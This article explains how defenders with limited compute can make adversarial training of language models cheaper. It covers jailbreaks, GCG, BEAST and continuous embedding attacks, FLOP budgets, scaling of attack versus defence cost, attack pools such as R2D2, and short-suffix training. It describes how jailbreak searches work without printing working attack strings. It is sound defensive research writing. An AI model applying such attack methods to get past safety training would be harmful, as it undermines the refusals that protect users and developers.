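# How defenders with limited compute can make adversarial training of language models cheaper

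## What adversarial training does and where its cost comes from

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning model harder to manipulate. The developer searches for inputs that make the model fail, trains it to handle them correctly, and repeats. Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers and later applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. With language models it takes a lot of computation, and finding the attacks usually takes far more than training on them. How much of this computation a developer with few processors can skip, and how much protection is lost by skipping it, depends on what the computation is for.

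The most important attack on chatbots is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, such as requests for help with fraud or a cyberattack. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a request presented as part of a role-play, and others end in a string of nonsense found by a computer search. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that developers have to both teach a model to refuse and make its refusals hold up against jailbreaks. Adversarial training is one way to do the latter.

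### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard mathematical form. Write θ for the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), x for an input, y for the right answer and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker may add to x any change δ from a set S of permitted changes. The developer then tries to solve

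min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. The maximum inside the brackets is the attack: with the model held fixed, find the permitted change that does the most damage. The part of the training program that carries out this search is the inner loop. The minimum outside is the training, and the outer loop carries it out by adjusting the parameters so that the loss on the attacked inputs falls. If the loss stays small even at the worst permitted change, then no permitted change can fool the model.

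The inner problem is NP-hard, as *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes, so no efficient general method for solving it exactly is known. Developers instead take a set number of steps in the direction that raises the loss. This looked good enough for small image classifiers, where Mądry's group found that the loss levelled off after a few steps and that 100,000 random restarts on the same image ended at very similar values. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that in practice people stop the search early, and that the resulting parameter update can be misleading if the attack they have by then is well short of the worst one, a risk that comes with any saving in the inner loop.

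Language models need a modified version, which *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes. The inner loop starts from a harmful request and a specific harmful reply, and looks for the change to the request that makes that reply most likely. The outer loop then raises the probability of a refusal and lowers the probability of the harmful reply. The two loops optimise slightly different things, so "min-max" is a loose description. The outer loop can also train on ordinary conversations. Work on R2D2, a 2024 method that trains on text attacks, found that without them the model can end up refusing everything.

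In practice, adversarial training often runs in rounds. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) mostly studied classifiers built from language models, such as a spam filter. In each round they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added these to a pool of earlier ones, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%. But at any one model size, an attacker could match a doubling of the defender's compute by less than doubling their own, so it matters how much compute defence takes.

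### Attacks on text and attacks on vectors

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers can process. An attack can change either the tokens or the embeddings, and the two approaches require vastly different amounts of compute.

A token-level attack consists of actual text. The most common kind in research is the suffix attack, which adds a string to the end of the prompt. Even a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, which is small for current models, allows more than 10^89 suffixes of 20 tokens. Because tokens are discrete, the search cannot improve a suffix through small, continuous changes. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the standard search method, uses the model's gradient (the direction in which small changes would raise or lower the loss) to shortlist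 promising substitutions, but it still has to run the model on each candidate it tests. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that GCG's original settings use 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 runs of the model for one suffix.

A continuous attack leaves the tokens unchanged and adds a small vector to each embedding, so the attacker can use the gradient directly. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the attacker repeatedly takes a step along the gradient and shrinks the added vector if it exceeds a set size. Xhonneux and colleagues used ten steps in their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT). The altered embeddings need not correspond to any text a user could type, so experiments must settle whether a model trained on them also resists real jailbreaks, as CAT requires.

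The threat model determines which attacks belong in the set S. It consists of assumptions about what attackers can change, what they can see and what resources they have. An attacker who holds the model's weights can compute gradients and run GCG, while one who only has access to a chat window must guess from the replies or prepare the attack on another model. Leaving an attack out of S can leave the model vulnerable to it, even if S contains a similar one. When Howe and colleagues trained classifiers against attack strings at the end of the prompt, no model size reliably resisted the same kind of string at the beginning.

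The usual score for a defence is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked inputs on which the model fails. Howe and colleagues count only inputs that the model handled correctly before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes are not counted as vulnerability. ASR also depends on how long the attacker keeps trying, which a single figure does not show. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple attack, which wraps requests in ready-made templates, on two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. Reaching a 50% success rate took 2.8 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one, even though the success rates after ten attempts were close, at 94% for the larger model and 99% for the smaller.

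### Three measures of cost

The first measure is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Almost all the work in a language model is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A forward pass, which runs a model with N parameters on T tokens, therefore takes about 2NT FLOPs. Training also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as many, 4NT, so one full update takes about 6NT. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used this estimate, and it remains a standard one. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with size, applies the same factor of six. The estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. By Kaplan's formula, including it would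 add less than half a percent for 200 tokens in a model whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries, a common width at 7 billion parameters.

*TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models for satellite data, splits the 4NT of the backward pass into two equal parts. Carrying the gradient back through the layers towards the input takes 2NT, and computing how each weight should change takes the other 2NT. A continuous attack changes the input but not the weights, so it can skip the weight gradients. One attack step then takes 4NT, 2NT for the forward pass and 2NT for the backward pass.

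GPU-hours, the time graphics processors are in use, are closer than FLOPs to what a developer pays for. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs for comparing attacks because the processor, the software and the number of inputs run in parallel can change the elapsed time by orders of magnitude while the arithmetic stays the same. But a defender who rents the machines pays for that time. GCG can test its 512 candidates in parallel, but its 500 rounds must run one after another. When training is spread over several processors, each backward pass also triggers an exchange of gradients between them, as *JAGG* (2026) describes for image-generating models. This exchange takes time but adds hardly anything to the FLOP count.

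Peak memory, the most data that the processors must hold at any one time, determines whether the job can run. At 16 bits each, 7 billion weights take up 14 gigabytes. Updating all of them with Adam, the usual optimiser, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for every weight, which brings the total to at least 56 gigabytes before counting the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. A 40-gigabyte card can therefore run the model easily but doesn't have enough memory to update all its weights this way.

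A method can greatly reduce one of these measures and barely change another. Replacing 256,000 forward passes with ten gradient steps removes nearly all the FLOPs of the search, but it barely reduces peak memory, because memory use peaks during the parameter update, which is unchanged. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added alongside them, mainly saves memory, because it eliminates most of the gradients and running averages. The gradient must still pass through every frozen layer, as *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) also notes for models with some of their weights frozen, so LoRA still needs about 4NT of the original 6NT FLOPs. This agrees with the figure of roughly 67% of full training compute in Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*. Some techniques save memory by using more FLOPs. In *Reducing Activation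 Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), the program discards some intermediate results and recalculates them when the backward pass needs them, which adds very little work on short texts.

### A worked example

The figures below are for a model with 7 billion parameters and one training example of 200 tokens, including the request, the attack and the reply. They are illustrative and were calculated from the estimates above, not measured. The last column assumes a processor that sustains 10^14 FLOPs per second, a round number chosen for convenience.

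| Operation | FLOPs | Multiple of one update | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One forward pass (2NT) | 2.8 × 10^12 | 0.33 | 0.03 seconds |
| One full training update (6NT) | 8.4 × 10^12 | 1 | 0.08 seconds |
| Ten continuous attack steps (10 × 4NT) | 5.6 × 10^13 | 6.7 | 0.6 seconds |
| Token search of 256,000 forward passes | 7.2 × 10^17 | about 85,000 | 2 hours |

At that rate, a thousand token-level attacks would take one processor about 2,000 hours. Xhonneux and colleagues report using at least 1,904 GPU-hours for all the experiments in their paper.

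The figure of 85,000 updates is near the top of the range. A suffix search can store its computation for the unchanged text before the suffix and process only what follows. Howe and colleagues found that attacks at the start of the prompt take much more compute because they can't reuse work in this way. If only 40 of the 200 tokens needed fresh computation, the search would use as much compute as about 17,000 updates. Shorter searches are also common. R2D2 uses 2,565 forward passes per attack, and Ehghaghi and colleagues, who were testing models rather than training them, stopped GCG after ten rounds of 128 candidates. Even those 1,280 passes would use as much compute as 400 updates.

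With LoRA, an update and an attack step each take about 4NT of compute, so adding ten continuous attack steps to each update should make training about eleven times as long. This is consistent with the results of Xhonneux and colleagues, who trained with LoRA and report an increase of an order of magnitude. Continuous attacks take much less compute than a token search, but they still account for most of the training time.

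### Where a defender can save

The total compute for adversarial training is roughly the number of attacked examples multiplied by the compute for one search plus one update. With full token searches, the update is about a thousandth of a percent of the total, so savings outside the search make almost no difference. A defender can reduce the search compute by shortening each search, reusing its results over several updates, or searching over vectors instead of tokens.

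The number of parameters updated matters more once the search uses less compute, but its effect on total compute is still small. In the example, with ten continuous steps, the update accounts for 13% of the FLOPs, and LoRA removes a third of that, or about 4% of the total. LoRA's main benefit is that training fits into less memory.

The compute required for adversarial training grows with the number of training examples. Each example requires a search for an attack and a model update, even if the model learns nothing new from it, so a smaller set that covers more kinds of attack could reduce the compute used for both.

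The choice of model affects every term, because the parameter count N appears in the compute for both the search and the update. Halving N halves the compute per example, but it may not halve the compute needed to reach a given level of robustness. Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same level, though in their experiments these models still used more FLOPs overall.

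## How the costs of attack and defence grow together

A developer who makes adversarial training ten times more efficient can get the same protection with a tenth of the compute, or use as much compute as before and get a more robust model. The gain in robustness depends on how quickly the compute needed for a successful attack rises as the defender uses more. Howe and colleagues measured this for language models, after research on image classifiers had suggested that large increases in compute bring only small gains in robustness.

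### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

Larger models and training budgets had brought large gains in ordinary machine learning. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) tested whether scaling would also make models robust by comparing adversarially trained image classifiers of different sizes. They found that robustness did not improve in proportion to size, and concluded that researchers would have to look beyond adding compute.

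Part of the trouble was that developers had divided their compute badly between model size and training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from its size and its data, to find the best division for a given budget. The previous best classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, had 267 million parameters. For the same training budget, the formulas gave a best size of 79 million. A network of that size classified 71.59% of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, which was about one percentage point better than the previous best. A larger network trained on 500 million images reached 73.71%, still misclassifying more than a quarter of the images.

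Scores like these come from a fixed set of attacks, so they can't measure how much more compute an attacker would need to beat the improved model. Howe and colleagues note that hardly anyone working on vision or language models had compared how the compute needed by attackers and defenders grows.

### How Howe and colleagues measured the two costs

Howe and colleagues got most of their results from Pythia, a family of ten open language models that were all pretrained (given their initial training on a very large body of text) on the same roughly 300 billion tokens. Pythia models are weak by current standards, but because they share their data and design, differences between them mostly reflect size. The researchers replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that picks between two labels, producing classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They did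 the same with models from the more capable Qwen2.5 family, then trained each classifier on 20,000 examples of its task.

Six of the seven tasks were classification tasks: recognising spam, telling whether a film review was positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords matched, and saying which of two words was longer. The seventh, StrongREJECT, tested whether the chat versions of Qwen2.5 refused harmful requests, with GPT-4o judging the replies. Attacks on classifiers are easy to score because the label is either right or wrong, and classification takes little enough compute to repeat over a thousandfold range of model sizes. The comparison of attack and defence compute covers only classifiers, so it is only indirectly relevant to chatbots, although a developer can use a harmlessness classifier to filter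 a chatbot's output.

All three are suffix attacks. The simplest tries random ten-token suffixes until one works or the budget runs out. GCG also uses a ten-token suffix and tests 128 candidates at each step. BEAST, which doesn't need the model's gradients, builds a 25-token suffix one token at a time. At each step it keeps the seven best partial suffixes and tests 49 extensions of them, so a full run takes 1,225 tests, compared with 16,384 for 128 steps of GCG.

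The researchers used GCG for adversarial training and increased the search from 8 steps to 64 as training went on, because after several rounds a model resisted the short searches almost completely. The smallest models went through 60 rounds and the largest through 5.

They then counted the FLOPs used by the attacker and by the defender, and divided each count by the FLOPs used to pretrain the model. This makes Pythia models of different sizes easy to compare, because the compute for a GCG step and the compute for pretraining both grow in proportion to the number of parameters. On inputs of the same length, 100 steps of GCG take the same fraction of pretraining compute on the smallest model as on the largest. A rise in the attacker's fraction therefore means that the attacker has to search for longer, and not just that the model is bigger.

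The attacker's success rate rose smoothly with compute. When the logarithm of the odds of success is plotted against the logarithm of attack compute, the results lie close to a straight line, so each doubling of compute multiplies the odds by about the same factor. For each stage of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues found the compute GCG needed to succeed on 2% of inputs, interpolating between search steps where necessary. They plotted this against the compute used for adversarial training up to that point, with both axes logarithmic.

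### Attack costs rise more slowly than defence spending

On such a plot, a slope of 1 means that doubling the compute used for defence doubles the compute needed for attack. In the main figure, which covers the spam task and nine Pythia models of up to 6.7 billion parameters, the slope is below 1 for every model, so the attacker's success rate goes up if both sides double their compute. Howe and colleagues draw the same conclusion for all the models they studied.

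The researchers also found that the curves for larger models lie higher and further to the left. When two developers use the same fraction of pretraining compute on adversarial training, attacking the larger model takes a larger fraction of its pretraining compute. The researchers suggest that if this trend continues, a sufficiently large model could take more compute to attack than to defend.

This is consistent with the slopes, because each slope describes a developer who keeps the same model and trains it for longer. A developer who also switches to larger models moves to a higher curve each time, so the cost of attack could rise faster than the cost of defence. Defenders with little compute will struggle to do this, since larger models cost more to train and run. The slope at a fixed size is therefore more relevant to them, and any long-run advantage for defence would mostly go to the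 biggest developers.

The experiments measure the slopes only roughly. The largest models went through only five rounds of adversarial training, so each of their curves has just a handful of points, covering roughly a tenfold range of compute. With 500 test inputs, an attack success rate of 2% amounts to about ten misclassified emails. Howe and colleagues plot the slopes as curves and give no numerical values, so the data support the claim that the slopes are below 1 much better than any particular figure. The harmlessness task, the closest of the six to chatbot safety, was also too hard for these models. Even the largest Qwen2.5 model chose the right conversation only about 71% of the time before any attack, when guessing would give 50%.

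### What changed from the earlier version

An earlier version of the work found a more encouraging slope. In an October 2024 talk, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, co-author Adam Gleave reported that the cost of attack grew in proportion to spending on adversarial training, so a developer could double the cost of attack by doubling that spending. However, defenders had to spend orders of magnitude more than attackers. Gleave concluded that adversarial training worked, and was much more efficient than just making the model bigger, but would have to become orders of magnitude cheaper to be a viable defence.

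His results covered two attacks and only Pythia models. In the earlier written version, Howe and colleagues set the attacker's target at a 5% success rate, and the slope varied by task. It was below 1 on film reviews, but on spam it was about 1 for the smaller models and possibly lower for the larger ones. For the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, they added Qwen2.5 models and the BEAST attack, lowered the target in the main figure to 2%, and found slopes below 1 throughout.

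The lower target may explain part of the change. In the earlier experiments on spam, adversarial training reduced the attacker's success rate and also flattened the line relating success to compute. When that line flattens, the compute needed to reach a high success rate grows by a larger factor than the compute needed to reach a low one. The same models would therefore show a steeper slope at a 5% target than at 2%. This is an inference from the shape of the curves, and the new experiments may differ in other ways that matter as much. But it means the slope depends partly on the attacker's target success rate, so it isn't a fixed property of adversarial training.

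The two versions also differ on the effect of model size. In the talk, Gleave said that the balance between attack and defence barely changed with scale, since larger models are harder to exploit but also more worth exploiting. In the later version, the curves move in the defender's favour as models grow. That version compares only the compute each side uses, so it doesn't contradict his point that larger models are more valuable targets.

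A slope below 1 is considerably worse for a defender than a slope of 1. Suppose that defence now takes a thousand times as much compute as an attack. If the slope is 1, that ratio holds at every budget, so a method that needs a thousandth of the compute closes the gap for good. If the slope is below 1, the ratio rises as budgets grow, and a saving that is large enough today will be too small later.

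### Does defence already cost more than attack?

A slope below 1 describes only how fast the compute needed for attack and for defence grows. It could mean that defence will come to need more compute than attack only if attack needed more at the start. In these experiments, attack already needed much less.

The defences in Howe and colleagues' main figure used between about 0.01% and 1% of pretraining compute. In a similar figure, for models with very little adversarial training, one GCG attack of up to 128 steps used around 0.00001% to 0.0001% of pretraining compute. Even the largest attack in that range used only about a hundredth as much compute as the smallest defence in the main figure.

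A rough calculation from the researchers' settings explains the gap. The table assumes the 6.7-billion-parameter model, 200-token emails, no stored computation, and the same processor as the earlier worked example. One GCG step takes about 262NT FLOPs, nearly all for running the model on 128 candidates.

| Operation | GCG steps | FLOPs | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attack of 128 steps | 128 | 4.5 × 10^16 | 7.5 minutes |
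| Five rounds of adversarial training | about 41,600 | 1.5 × 10^19 | 41 hours |
| Pretraining | none | 1.2 × 10^22 | 3.8 years |

The defender attacks 200 emails in each of five rounds, using about 19 steps per email in the first round and 64 in the last. Together, these 1,000 attacks use about 325 times as much compute as the attacker's single long attack. Model size and email length hardly affect this ratio, because both sides run the same kind of search on the same model. A single attack would use more compute than the defence only if the trained model resisted it for more than 41,600 steps.

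At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the attack would cost 25 cents and the training about $80. In the earlier version of the paper, Howe and colleagues pointed out that a hundredfold increase in the cost of an attack means something very different if the attack starts at one cent than if it starts at $10,000. Here, such an increase would bring the cost to $25, which is unlikely to stop a serious attacker. Five rounds of training use about 0.12% of pretraining compute, a small addition for the company that trained the model from scratch. That percentage can mislead defenders who downloaded the model for free, because they have no pretraining compute of their own to compare the 41 hours with.

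The ratio of 325 compares the compute used for the whole defence with that used for an attack on one email, which succeeds only 2% of the time. A spammer who doesn't care which message gets through would need about 50 attempts on average, so one success takes about 50 times as much compute as one attempt. The defence takes between six and seven times as much compute as one success. A spammer who needs a particular email to get through may have to use far more compute than the 2% figure implies, or may fail altogether.

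Attackers can also try many times, while the defender does adversarial training once per model. After 325 attempts of this length, the attackers would together have used as much compute as the defender, and a popular service could face many more attempts than that. This comparison of totals is of limited use, though, because separate attackers don't pool their compute, and each considers only whether they have enough for their own attack. Howe and colleagues ran a new search for every input, but an attacker who finds a string that works on many inputs needs only one search for all of them, and anyone can copy a published string without searching. The defender has to train again for the next model, and perhaps again when someone invents a new kind of attack.

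Defence already costs more than a single attack attempt, so the claim that it "will come to" cost more is wrong about the present if it refers to one attempt. If it refers to all attackers' combined spending, its truth depends on how many attackers there are and how often they can reuse their work, which these experiments don't measure. A slope below 1 does imply that, for a given model and method, the ratio of defence cost to the cost of one attempt rises as the defender spends more.

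### What a cheaper method is worth

A curve that is straight on logarithmic axes corresponds to the formula

A = k·D^s

where D is the compute spent on defence, A is the compute needed for an attack at the chosen success rate, s is the slope and k is a constant that sets the overall level. Since the actual slopes aren't available as numbers, the examples below use s = 0.5 and s = 0.8. At 0.5, a defender has to spend four times as much to double the attacker's cost. At 0.8, 2.4 times as much is enough.

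Now suppose that a new method makes adversarial training g times more efficient, so that each FLOP does the work of g FLOPs under the old method. A defender who keeps spending D gets the protection that used to cost gD, and the attacker's cost becomes

A = k·(gD)^s = g^s · k·D^s

If a defender keeps spending D after adversarial training becomes g times more efficient, the attacker's cost rises by a factor of g^s, where s is the slope of the attacker's cost against the defender's on a log-log plot. When s is below 1, returns diminish, so a tenfold efficiency gain raises the attacker's cost by a factor of only 3.2 if s = 0.5 and 6.3 if s = 0.8. A defender who would rather save money can spend D/g and leave the attacker's cost unchanged, which cuts the defender's spending tenfold whatever the value of s.

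The same formula shows where the two costs are equal. Setting A = D gives

D = k^(1/(1−s))

An attack costs more than the defence below this level of spending and less above it. The efficiency gain replaces k with k·g^s, which multiplies this level by g^(s/(1−s)). With g = 10, that factor is 10 if s = 0.5 and 10,000 if s = 0.8.

| Effect of a tenfold efficiency gain | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
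| Rise in attack cost at unchanged defence spending | 3.2-fold | 6.3-fold |
| Fall in defence spending at unchanged attack cost | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| Rise in the spending level at which A = D | 10-fold | 10,000-fold |

The 10,000-fold shift in the crossing point matters only if attack starts out needing more compute than defence, because the defender can then use much more compute before losing the advantage. In the spam experiments, the defender is already above the crossing point. If defence takes 100 times as much compute as one attack, making the two equal without reducing the defender's compute requires g^s to reach 100. That takes a 10,000-fold gain if s = 0.5 and about a 320-fold gain if s = 0.8. If the defender instead keeps the present level of protection and reduces its compute, a 100-fold gain is enough. Both options require a gain of at least two orders of magnitude, so Gleave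 was right to ask for improvements of orders of magnitude.

More practically, the exponent s/(1−s) can be used to estimate how long an efficiency gain lasts. Suppose an attacker's budget only just covers an attack today, and both sides double their budgets every year. Without any efficiency gain, the attacker's budget immediately exceeds the cost of attack, because that cost rises more slowly than the budget. A single tenfold gain keeps the cost above the attacker's budget for about 3.3 years if s = 0.5, or 13.3 years if s = 0.8. After that, the attacker gains ground at the same rate as before. A gain that leaves s unchanged therefore only delays the attacker, and the length of the delay depends heavily on the slope s, which nobody has measured precisely.

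Steady gains in training efficiency could keep the attacker out for as long as they continued. With both budgets doubling every year, training would have to become twice as efficient each year if s = 0.5, and about 19% more efficient if s = 0.8. But attackers improve their methods too, and because s is below 1, the defender needs a larger gain to cancel out each of theirs. If someone finds an attack that needs a tenth of the compute, the defender needs a 100-fold gain in efficiency at s = 0.5 and an 18-fold gain at s = 0.8.

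This analysis treats g as a true gain in efficiency, but a new method's advertised saving in FLOPs may overstate that gain. Suppose a new method uses a hundredth of the standard method's usual compute, but the standard method could produce a model equally hard to attack with a tenth of that usual compute. The new method's gain is then tenfold, and the rest of the apparent saving comes from giving the model less protection. To find g, a researcher has to compare how much compute each method needs to make a model equally hard to attack.

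A new method might also change the slope s. Howe and colleagues trained their models only on text attacks, so their curves don't show the slope for training on continuous attacks. If it were above 1, each doubling of the defender's compute would more than double the compute needed for an attack, and the long-run trend would favour the defender. The slope could just as well be lower than for text attacks, and then a method that seemed more efficient with little compute would lose its advantage with more.

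## Reusing and shortening text attacks during training

A defender who trains on real text attacks needs a token search to find them, but doesn't need to run a full search for every training example. The defender can reuse earlier attacks, stop each search early, or search for shorter strings. The model then trains on attacks that are older or weaker than a determined attacker's, so it may end up less robust.

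### A pool of stored attacks

The usual baseline is R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), which *HarmBench* (2024) introduced along with a standard set of jailbreak tests. The paper reports that GCG needs 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, to find one attack on a 7-billion-parameter model. R2D2 reduces the search time per update by spreading each search over many updates.

The program keeps a pool of 180 attacks, each pairing a prompt with the harmful reply it should produce. Before each update, it draws 8 attacks at random and improves each with 5 steps of GCG against the current model. It trains the model on the improved attacks and returns them to the pool, so the next search on each one resumes from the improved text. The training loss includes the term −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the harmful reply. This term rises steeply as p approaches 1. Two further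 terms train the model to give a fixed refusal and to answer ordinary prompts well. Every 50 updates, the program resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied.

At that rate, a stored attack would last 250 updates on average, receiving about 55 steps of GCG and supplying 11 training examples. The whole run of 500 updates uses 4,000 attacked examples and 20,000 steps. A separate 500-step search for each example would take 2 million steps, a hundred times as many.

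The saving in time was smaller. At 20 minutes each, 4,000 searches would take about 1,330 GPU-hours. The R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours, including the updates, so the pool made training roughly ten times faster. Part of that gain comes from using weaker attacks, with 55 steps instead of 500.

GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the resulting model, which started from Mistral 7B. They succeeded 31.8% and 30.2% of the time against the next best models, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2. Across a wider range of attacks, however, both Llama models did better than the R2D2 model. R2D2 helped least against methods unlike GCG, such as PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request. The R2D2 model scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 6.5 for the developer's own chat version of Mistral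 7B.

These comparisons use models that were trained differently, so they can't show how much robustness the model lost by training with the pool. Measuring that loss would require training the same model with a full search for every example, which would take about a week on the same eight processors.

### Keeping the pool from going stale

Every update changes the model, so an attack that worked on an earlier version may fail on the current one. Training on an attack that no longer works teaches the model very little. A pool of stale attacks can also mislead the defender, because the model may resist everything in the pool and still fail against attacks found by a new search.

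Research on image classifiers gives some reason to think that attacks lose effectiveness slowly as a model trains. The method in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) carries altered images over from one pass through the training data to the next. This works because an attack on one version of a model often works on later versions too.

R2D2 updates each stored attack with five new steps before using it. Howe and colleagues instead keep a pool of unchanged attacks, add new ones in every round, and choose carefully which to train on. Their program trains on 1,000 examples per round, at most 800 of them from the pool.

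| Round | New attacks | Size of pool | Drawn from pool | Clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 800 |
| 2 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 600 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| 4 | 200 | 800 | 800 | 200 |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |

Over five rounds, 1,000 searches supply 2,800 attacked training examples, or 2.8 per search. In longer runs the ratio approaches four, because each later round uses 800 attacks but needs only 200 new searches.

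From the fifth round on, the pool holds more attacks than the program needs. The program ranks them by loss, with the most damaging attacks at the top, and separately by how recent they are. It then averages the two ranks and draws attacks at random, favoring higher-ranked ones. An attack 140 places lower in the combined ranking is half as likely to be drawn next.

Ranking attacks by loss puts stale ones near the bottom, because an attack that no longer works has a low loss. The ranking also takes little compute. Even if the program recalculates every loss on the current model, a pool of 12,000 attacks takes 12,000 runs of the model, less than 1% of what 200 new searches of 64 steps each would take.

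Ranking by recency could cause a problem in long runs. The smallest models went through 60 rounds, which gives a pool of 12,000 attacks. Even if the oldest attack in that pool has the highest loss, its combined rank is only about the middle, roughly level with a new attack with the lowest loss. A model could therefore become vulnerable to an old attack again without the program ever drawing that attack. This hardly matters in a five-round run, because the program draws most of the pool anyway. Howe and colleagues tested the procedure as a whole, so their results don't show how much the ranking contributes.

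*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) gives harder attacks more weight in the loss instead of sampling them more often. It trains on continuous attacks and reports much lower attack success rates, with about the same compute as earlier continuous methods.

### Stopping the search early

Howe and colleagues also saved compute by gradually increasing the number of GCG search steps, since a few steps are enough to fool the model early in training. Over five rounds, this takes 35% fewer steps than using the final number, 64, in every round.

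Models trained this way also resisted GCG attacks of 128 steps, twice as many as the longest search used in training. Defenders can therefore train with shorter searches than they expect attackers to run, at least when the attack is of the same kind and no more than twice as long.

In one experiment, a much weaker search was less useful. The researchers trained models on random suffixes, trying up to 2,048 for each example, about a quarter as many as 64 steps of GCG would test. This reduced GCG's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, and larger models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models learn to detect any odd suffix, while larger ones need training on more sophisticated attacks.

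### Training on shorter suffixes

Longer suffixes usually make stronger attacks. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that a defender worried about 100-token suffixes can train on much shorter ones. According to their theorem, the training length has to grow only with the square root of the attack length.

Fu and colleagues proved this for a system much simpler than a chatbot, a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) with a single layer and no non-linear operations. Its prompt contains N solved examples of a linear regression problem, each a list of d numbers with its correct answer, and it has to predict the answer for one more list. It picks up the rule from the prompt without any change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. The attacker adds M more solved examples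 to the end and may shift the numbers in each by a limited amount. Fu and colleagues argue that this resembles adding M tokens to a prompt, because a limited vocabulary also restricts what each token can be.

The theorem has several other conditions. The suffixes can't be much longer than the original prompt, the permitted shift must grow with √d, and the parameters must start from particular values. Training also minimises an upper bound on the attacked loss, not the loss itself, and runs until it converges. Under these conditions, the trained model's error under attack is at most

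O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴)

where M_train is the suffix length in training and M_test the length in the attack. The symbol O means "up to a constant factor". Only the last term depends on the suffix lengths, through the fraction M_test²/M_train⁴.

Suppose the attacker uses suffixes of length 100 and the defender trains on suffixes of length 10, the square root of 100. The fraction is then 100²/10⁴ = 1. If the attacker moves to length 400, the defender can keep the fraction at 1 by training on length 20, so the defender only has to double the training length when the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long.

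The theory doesn't specify the constant, so a defender facing 100-token suffixes might need to train on suffixes of 10 tokens, 30 if the constant is 3, or 100 if it is 10, which would save nothing. Training on longer suffixes also strengthens the guarantee. With a training length of 100, the fraction falls to 1/10,000, which is a much stronger guarantee than a length of 10 gives. The theorem describes how the training length must grow to keep a given guarantee, and it takes experiments to find a length that works.

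*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) extends the analysis to continuous attacks by adding an embedding layer to the simplified transformer.

### What the experiments found

Fu and colleagues tested five chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They used LoRA to train each model on GCG suffixes of 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 tokens, then attacked it with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens. The GCG search ran for 150 steps in training and 500 in the tests. The model replied ten times to each of 100 harmful requests, and an attack counted as successful if any of the ten replies was harmful.

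On all five models, GCG's success rate rose with the ratio √M_test/M_train, with a correlation above 0.7. Training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, including attacks with 120-token suffixes. The table gives GCG's success rates on two of these models and on Vicuna-13B, a larger model tested separately.

| Model | Training suffix | Attack with 20 tokens | 60 tokens | 100 tokens | 120 tokens |
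|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | no adversarial training | 99% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Vicuna-13B | 5 tokens | 30% | 55% | 70% | 68% |
| Vicuna-13B | 20 tokens | 11% | 6% | 8% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 tokens | 7% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Mistral-7B | 30 tokens | 8% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 20 tokens | 6% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 30 tokens | 2% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

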